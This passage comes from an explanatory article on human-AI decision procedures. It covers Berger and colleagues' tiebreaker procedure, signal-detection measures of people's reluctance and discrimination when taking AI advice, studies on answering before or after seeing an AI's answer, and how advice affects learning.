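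The main drawback of the procedure is that it needs an extra person. It takes between six and seven extra judgments for each additional correct decision in the rearrest data, about nine for the expert colonoscopies, and more than a hundred for the beer reviews. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the best people for tiebreaks, since only a minority of cases need one. For people in the least accurate third, the procedure beat AI advice by 17 points when the tiebreaker came from the most accurate third, but fell a point short of it when the tiebreaker came from their own third.

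Some of the gain may come from the second person's opinion rather than from keeping the advice hidden. The procedure added that opinion on every disputed case, while people who saw the AI's advice decided alone. A fairer test would let them refer disputed cases to a colleague too.

Berger and colleagues also examined 16 conditions from four of the datasets in which people received explanations or other information about the AI. The procedure was more accurate than the advisor arrangement in 11, about equal in two and less accurate in three. The three conditions where it was less accurate all came from the hotel reviews, where the AI was right 87% of the time but people working alone were right only 51% of the time, so their tiebreaks were little better than chance. With ordinary AI advice, people did 6.6 points worse than the procedure on these reviews, but when the screen also showed the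 AI's accuracy, they did 6 points better.

The reanalysis covers one procedure, and the advisors mostly gave just an answer or a probability. None of the studies varied how candid or agreeable the advisor was, so the reanalysis doesn't show that procedure matters more than the advisor's manner.

### Too little advice, and too little discrimination

The difference between the two arrangements comes from cases where the first person and the AI disagree. On average, they disagreed in about 34 of every 100 cases. The AI was right in 21 of those and the person in 13.

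When the AI was right, people who saw its advice switched to it 34% of the time, while independent tiebreakers reached the same answer 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while tiebreakers chose that answer only 47% of the time. Per 100 cases, people with advice settled about 17.5 of the 34 disagreements correctly, and tiebreakers settled about 21. Always siding with the AI would also have settled 21 correctly, so on these averages the tiebreaker procedure is about as accurate as the AI alone. Its advantage is that a person approves every decision, which matters where the law or the public requires someone to be accountable.

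Signal detection theory can show how much of this came from reluctance to take advice and how much from difficulty in telling good advice from bad. If z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, the two measures are

discrimination: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

reluctance: c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A c of zero means no general leaning toward or away from the advice, and a positive c means reluctance to follow it. At the average rates in these datasets, d′ is 0.43 and c is 0.63. The next table roughly estimates how much each failing harms people's judgments.

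| Response to the AI's advice | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Disagreements settled correctly, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 34% | 20% | 17.5 |
| No reluctance (c = 0) | 58% | 42% | 19.9 |
| Twice the discrimination (d′ = 0.86) | 42% | 15% | 20.0 |
| Both changes | 67% | 33% | 22.6 |

Removing the reluctance would help about as much as doubling people's ability to tell good advice from bad. Removing it should also be easier, since it only requires people to follow the AI more often. With either change alone, people would still do worse than the tiebreakers.

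Which of the two failings matters more depends on the task. With the hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that they could have matched or beaten the procedure just by taking more of its advice. With the book reviews, people working alone were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. They showed little reluctance to take advice, so they could have matched the procedure only with a large improvement in discrimination. Explanations had no consistent effect on either failing across the datasets.

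### When the AI is much better than the judge

The formula for final accuracy shows how these priorities change as AI improves. Take a judge who is right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 95% of the time, and assume their errors are independent. Both are right in 66.5% of cases, only the AI in 28.5% and only the judge in 3.5%. With a hit rate of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3, the judge's final accuracy is

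0.665 + 0.035 × 0.7 + 0.285 × 0.5 = 0.832

If the AI becomes more assertive and the rates rise to 0.7 and 0.5, accuracy is

0.665 + 0.035 × 0.5 + 0.285 × 0.7 = 0.882

The table sets these results beside the earlier example, in which the AI was right 80% of the time.

| Arrangement, with a judge who is right 70% of the time | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advisor (rates 0.5 and 0.3) | 0.778 | 0.832 |
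| Advisor that flags doubtful answers (0.5 and 0.15) | 0.799 | 0.837 |
| More assertive advisor (0.7 and 0.5) | 0.798 | 0.882 |
| Tiebreaker procedure | 0.826 | 0.889 |
| AI alone | 0.800 | 0.950 |

With the stronger AI, flagging doubt and sounding more assertive no longer help about equally: flagging adds half a point and assertiveness adds five. The judge has few false alarms to prevent with such an AI, so even if she never accepted another wrong answer, her accuracy would rise by only about one point. If the same caution also lowered her hit rate from 0.5 to 0.4, she would lose almost three. A trait that makes people more careful can therefore make them less accurate when the advisor is much better than they are.

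All of these arrangements do worse than copying the stronger AI. The tiebreaker procedure overrules the AI only when two people independently reach the opposite answer. If two independent advisors are each right 70% of the time, their agreement is as strong as evidence from a single source that is right 84.5% of the time. When they overrule an AI that is more accurate than that, they will be wrong more often than right.

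The example assumes that the AI is right 95% of the time on the cases at hand. An AI with that average may do much worse on an unusual kind of case, and the judge seldom knows its accuracy in advance. Still, according to Introzzi's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI generally did worse than the better of the two alone, especially on decisions where the AI was stronger.

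### Answering before or after the AI

A simpler change, which needs no second person, is to have the judge record an answer before seeing the AI's, then allow revisions. People already did this in three of the datasets that Berger and colleagues used (the deepfakes, the rearrest predictions and the smaller skin cancer study), and the tiebreaker procedure still scored 4.6 to 5.8 points higher. So answering first did not remove the problem, perhaps because people then defended their first answer.

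Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, saw this tendency clearly in 19 veterinary radiologists, who each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own. When the AI reported a finding, those who saw its answers from the start agreed 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first. Those who answered first revised only about 5% of the answers on which they and the AI disagreed. They also found the AI less useful than the other group did and, when they disagreed with it, were less inclined to ask for a colleague's opinion.

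Overall accuracy was 91% with the AI shown from the start and 90% with it shown later, and neither group took significantly longer. But overall accuracy was an insensitive measure, because only 7% of the findings were present and someone who always answered "absent" would have scored 93%. On the findings with the most reliable correct answers, the order had opposite effects.

| | AI shown from the start | Radiologist answers first |
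|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Taken at face value, these figures mean that answering first helps only if the AI is right on fewer than about two thirds of the findings. The differences are small and uncertain, but one would expect this pattern if answering first mainly makes people more reluctant to take advice.

Yin, Ngiam and colleagues (2025) found a more valuable effect in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*. Physicians thought aloud as they made diagnoses without AI, with AI advice shown alongside the case, or with advice shown after a first diagnosis. Those who diagnosed before seeing the advice were the most accurate, and those without AI were the least. Diagnosing first also led physicians to process the clinical information more thoroughly and engage more with the AI's reasoning. They were better at telling its correct advice from its incorrect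 advice, so answering first improved their discrimination rather than only making them more reluctant. The results may differ from the radiologists' because these physicians could examine the AI's reasoning, while the radiologists saw only answers and confidence scores.

Other experiments have found no clear difference between judging first and seeing the advice immediately. Introzzi had people in the United Kingdom estimate the asking prices of London homes from photographs and descriptions, with advice from Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model. Their estimates were off by an average of £125,411 without advice, £84,802 when the advice appeared with the photographs, and £79,004 when they made their own estimate before seeing it. The difference between the last two was not significant, and the AI alone did better than either, with an average error of £66,250. The order also had no significant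 effect on how close people's final estimates were to the AI's. Introzzi notes that Tejeda and colleagues also found no effect of order in 2022, in a task with noisy images.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 70 doctors worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate. Doctors who consulted the AI first scored 85%, and those who consulted it second scored 82%. The difference was not significant, with a confidence interval from about 2 points in favor of consulting the AI second to 8 points in favor of consulting it first. Both groups beat the 75% that doctors scored with ordinary reference sources. On the final diagnosis and next steps, though, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second.

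The AI's opinion may have been less useful when it came second because it was no longer independent. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The researchers had told the model to analyze the case before considering the doctor's views, but it doesn't seem to have done so. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when they were in the chat. When the AI went first, its list included all three of another doctor's diagnoses for the same case only 3% of the time. This comparison is exploratory, because the researchers made it after noticing the pattern in the transcripts, but the gap is large. A person who wants an independent second opinion from a chatbot should therefore write down her own answer and keep it out of the conversation.

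Users may not choose the order that works best for them. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) studied specialists who scored sleep recordings for arousals, or brief awakenings. When the specialists used the AI to check finished work, their counts improved about four times as much, relative to the AI's own performance, as when they had it from the start. The timing made no overall difference on measures of individual arousals. Many specialists still preferred to have the AI from the start because it made them feel faster and more confident.

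### Learning from advice and losing skill

People who never see the AI's answers can't learn from them. According to Schultze and colleagues, who tested whether advice on one question improves a judge's first estimate on the next, this is a real loss. In their first experiment, 189 students estimated the distances between European capitals. After answering ten questions alone, two of the three groups were shown another person's estimate each time they gave their own.

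| Average error, as a share of the true distance | First estimates, questions without advice | First estimates, later questions | Final estimates, later questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on the later questions | 63% | 47% | 43% |
| No advice | 65% | 70% | 71% |

By the end, people with advice were 28 points ahead of those without it. Only 5 of those points came from moving toward the advice on the current question, and the other 23 were already present in their first estimates. In the two later experiments, learning accounted for 76% to 94% of the benefit of good or moderately good advice. The weight of advice doesn't measure this learning, because it starts from a first estimate that earlier advice may already have improved.

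Schultze and colleagues think the advice gave people a frame of reference. A student whose distance estimates are always far above the advisor's can conclude that she is guessing too high and lower her next estimate. This would mostly help people who start with little sense of scale. The overconfident forecasting assistant also seems to have mostly helped such people. The averages in the table may therefore exaggerate how much a typical person learned. First estimates improved for 64% of the students who received advice, but also for 55% of those who did not.

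Good advice taught people more than bad advice did. In the third experiment, 84% of students improved with the best advisor from an earlier test, and 55% with the worst. Telling them how their advisor had ranked made no significant difference. The worst advisors did not significantly harm later estimates. In the second experiment, where students guessed the weights of objects, average errors were 235% with the worst advisor and 199% with none. However, the groups had only about 33 people each and varied widely, so some harm is possible.

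These experiments each lasted a single session, with advice available throughout, so they don't test the worry that people who depend on AI for months will become worse at working without it. Berger and colleagues cite early evidence that students who use AI as a crutch learn less, and studies in which people who relied on GPS learned their surroundings more slowly and less accurately. They also cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues that raised the same concern about doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI. That study was observational, so other changes in the doctors' work might explain its findings.

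The two sets of findings may be compatible. Schultze's students had to make each estimate before they saw the advice, so they kept practicing and could compare their answer with the advice. Someone who reads the AI's answer first can skip working out their own. Berger and colleagues mention a study by Kumar and colleagues, among those with better results for learning, in which people first tried to solve the problem themselves.

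*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports a more direct test, which did not support this idea. In the study, 552 American adults practiced judging ten health claims. One group saw the AI's answer first, another started with the evidence, and a third practiced with sources. About eight days later, 474 participants from the three groups judged 16 new claims without the AI's answers. The evidence-first group's odds of a correct judgment were about 21% lower than the answer-first group's, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). The result may not depend on order alone, because the AI's answers were always correct during practice and the groups also differed in whether people committed to an answer and what feedback they saw.

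A workplace that uses the tiebreaker procedure could let people learn from the AI by showing them its answer once the decision is final. Each judgment would remain independent of the AI's answer to that case. Over time, though, people would probably pick up some of the AI's systematic errors along with what it does well. They would then agree with it more often when both were wrong, and those cases would not reach a second person, because the procedure sends a case on only when the first person and the AI disagree.
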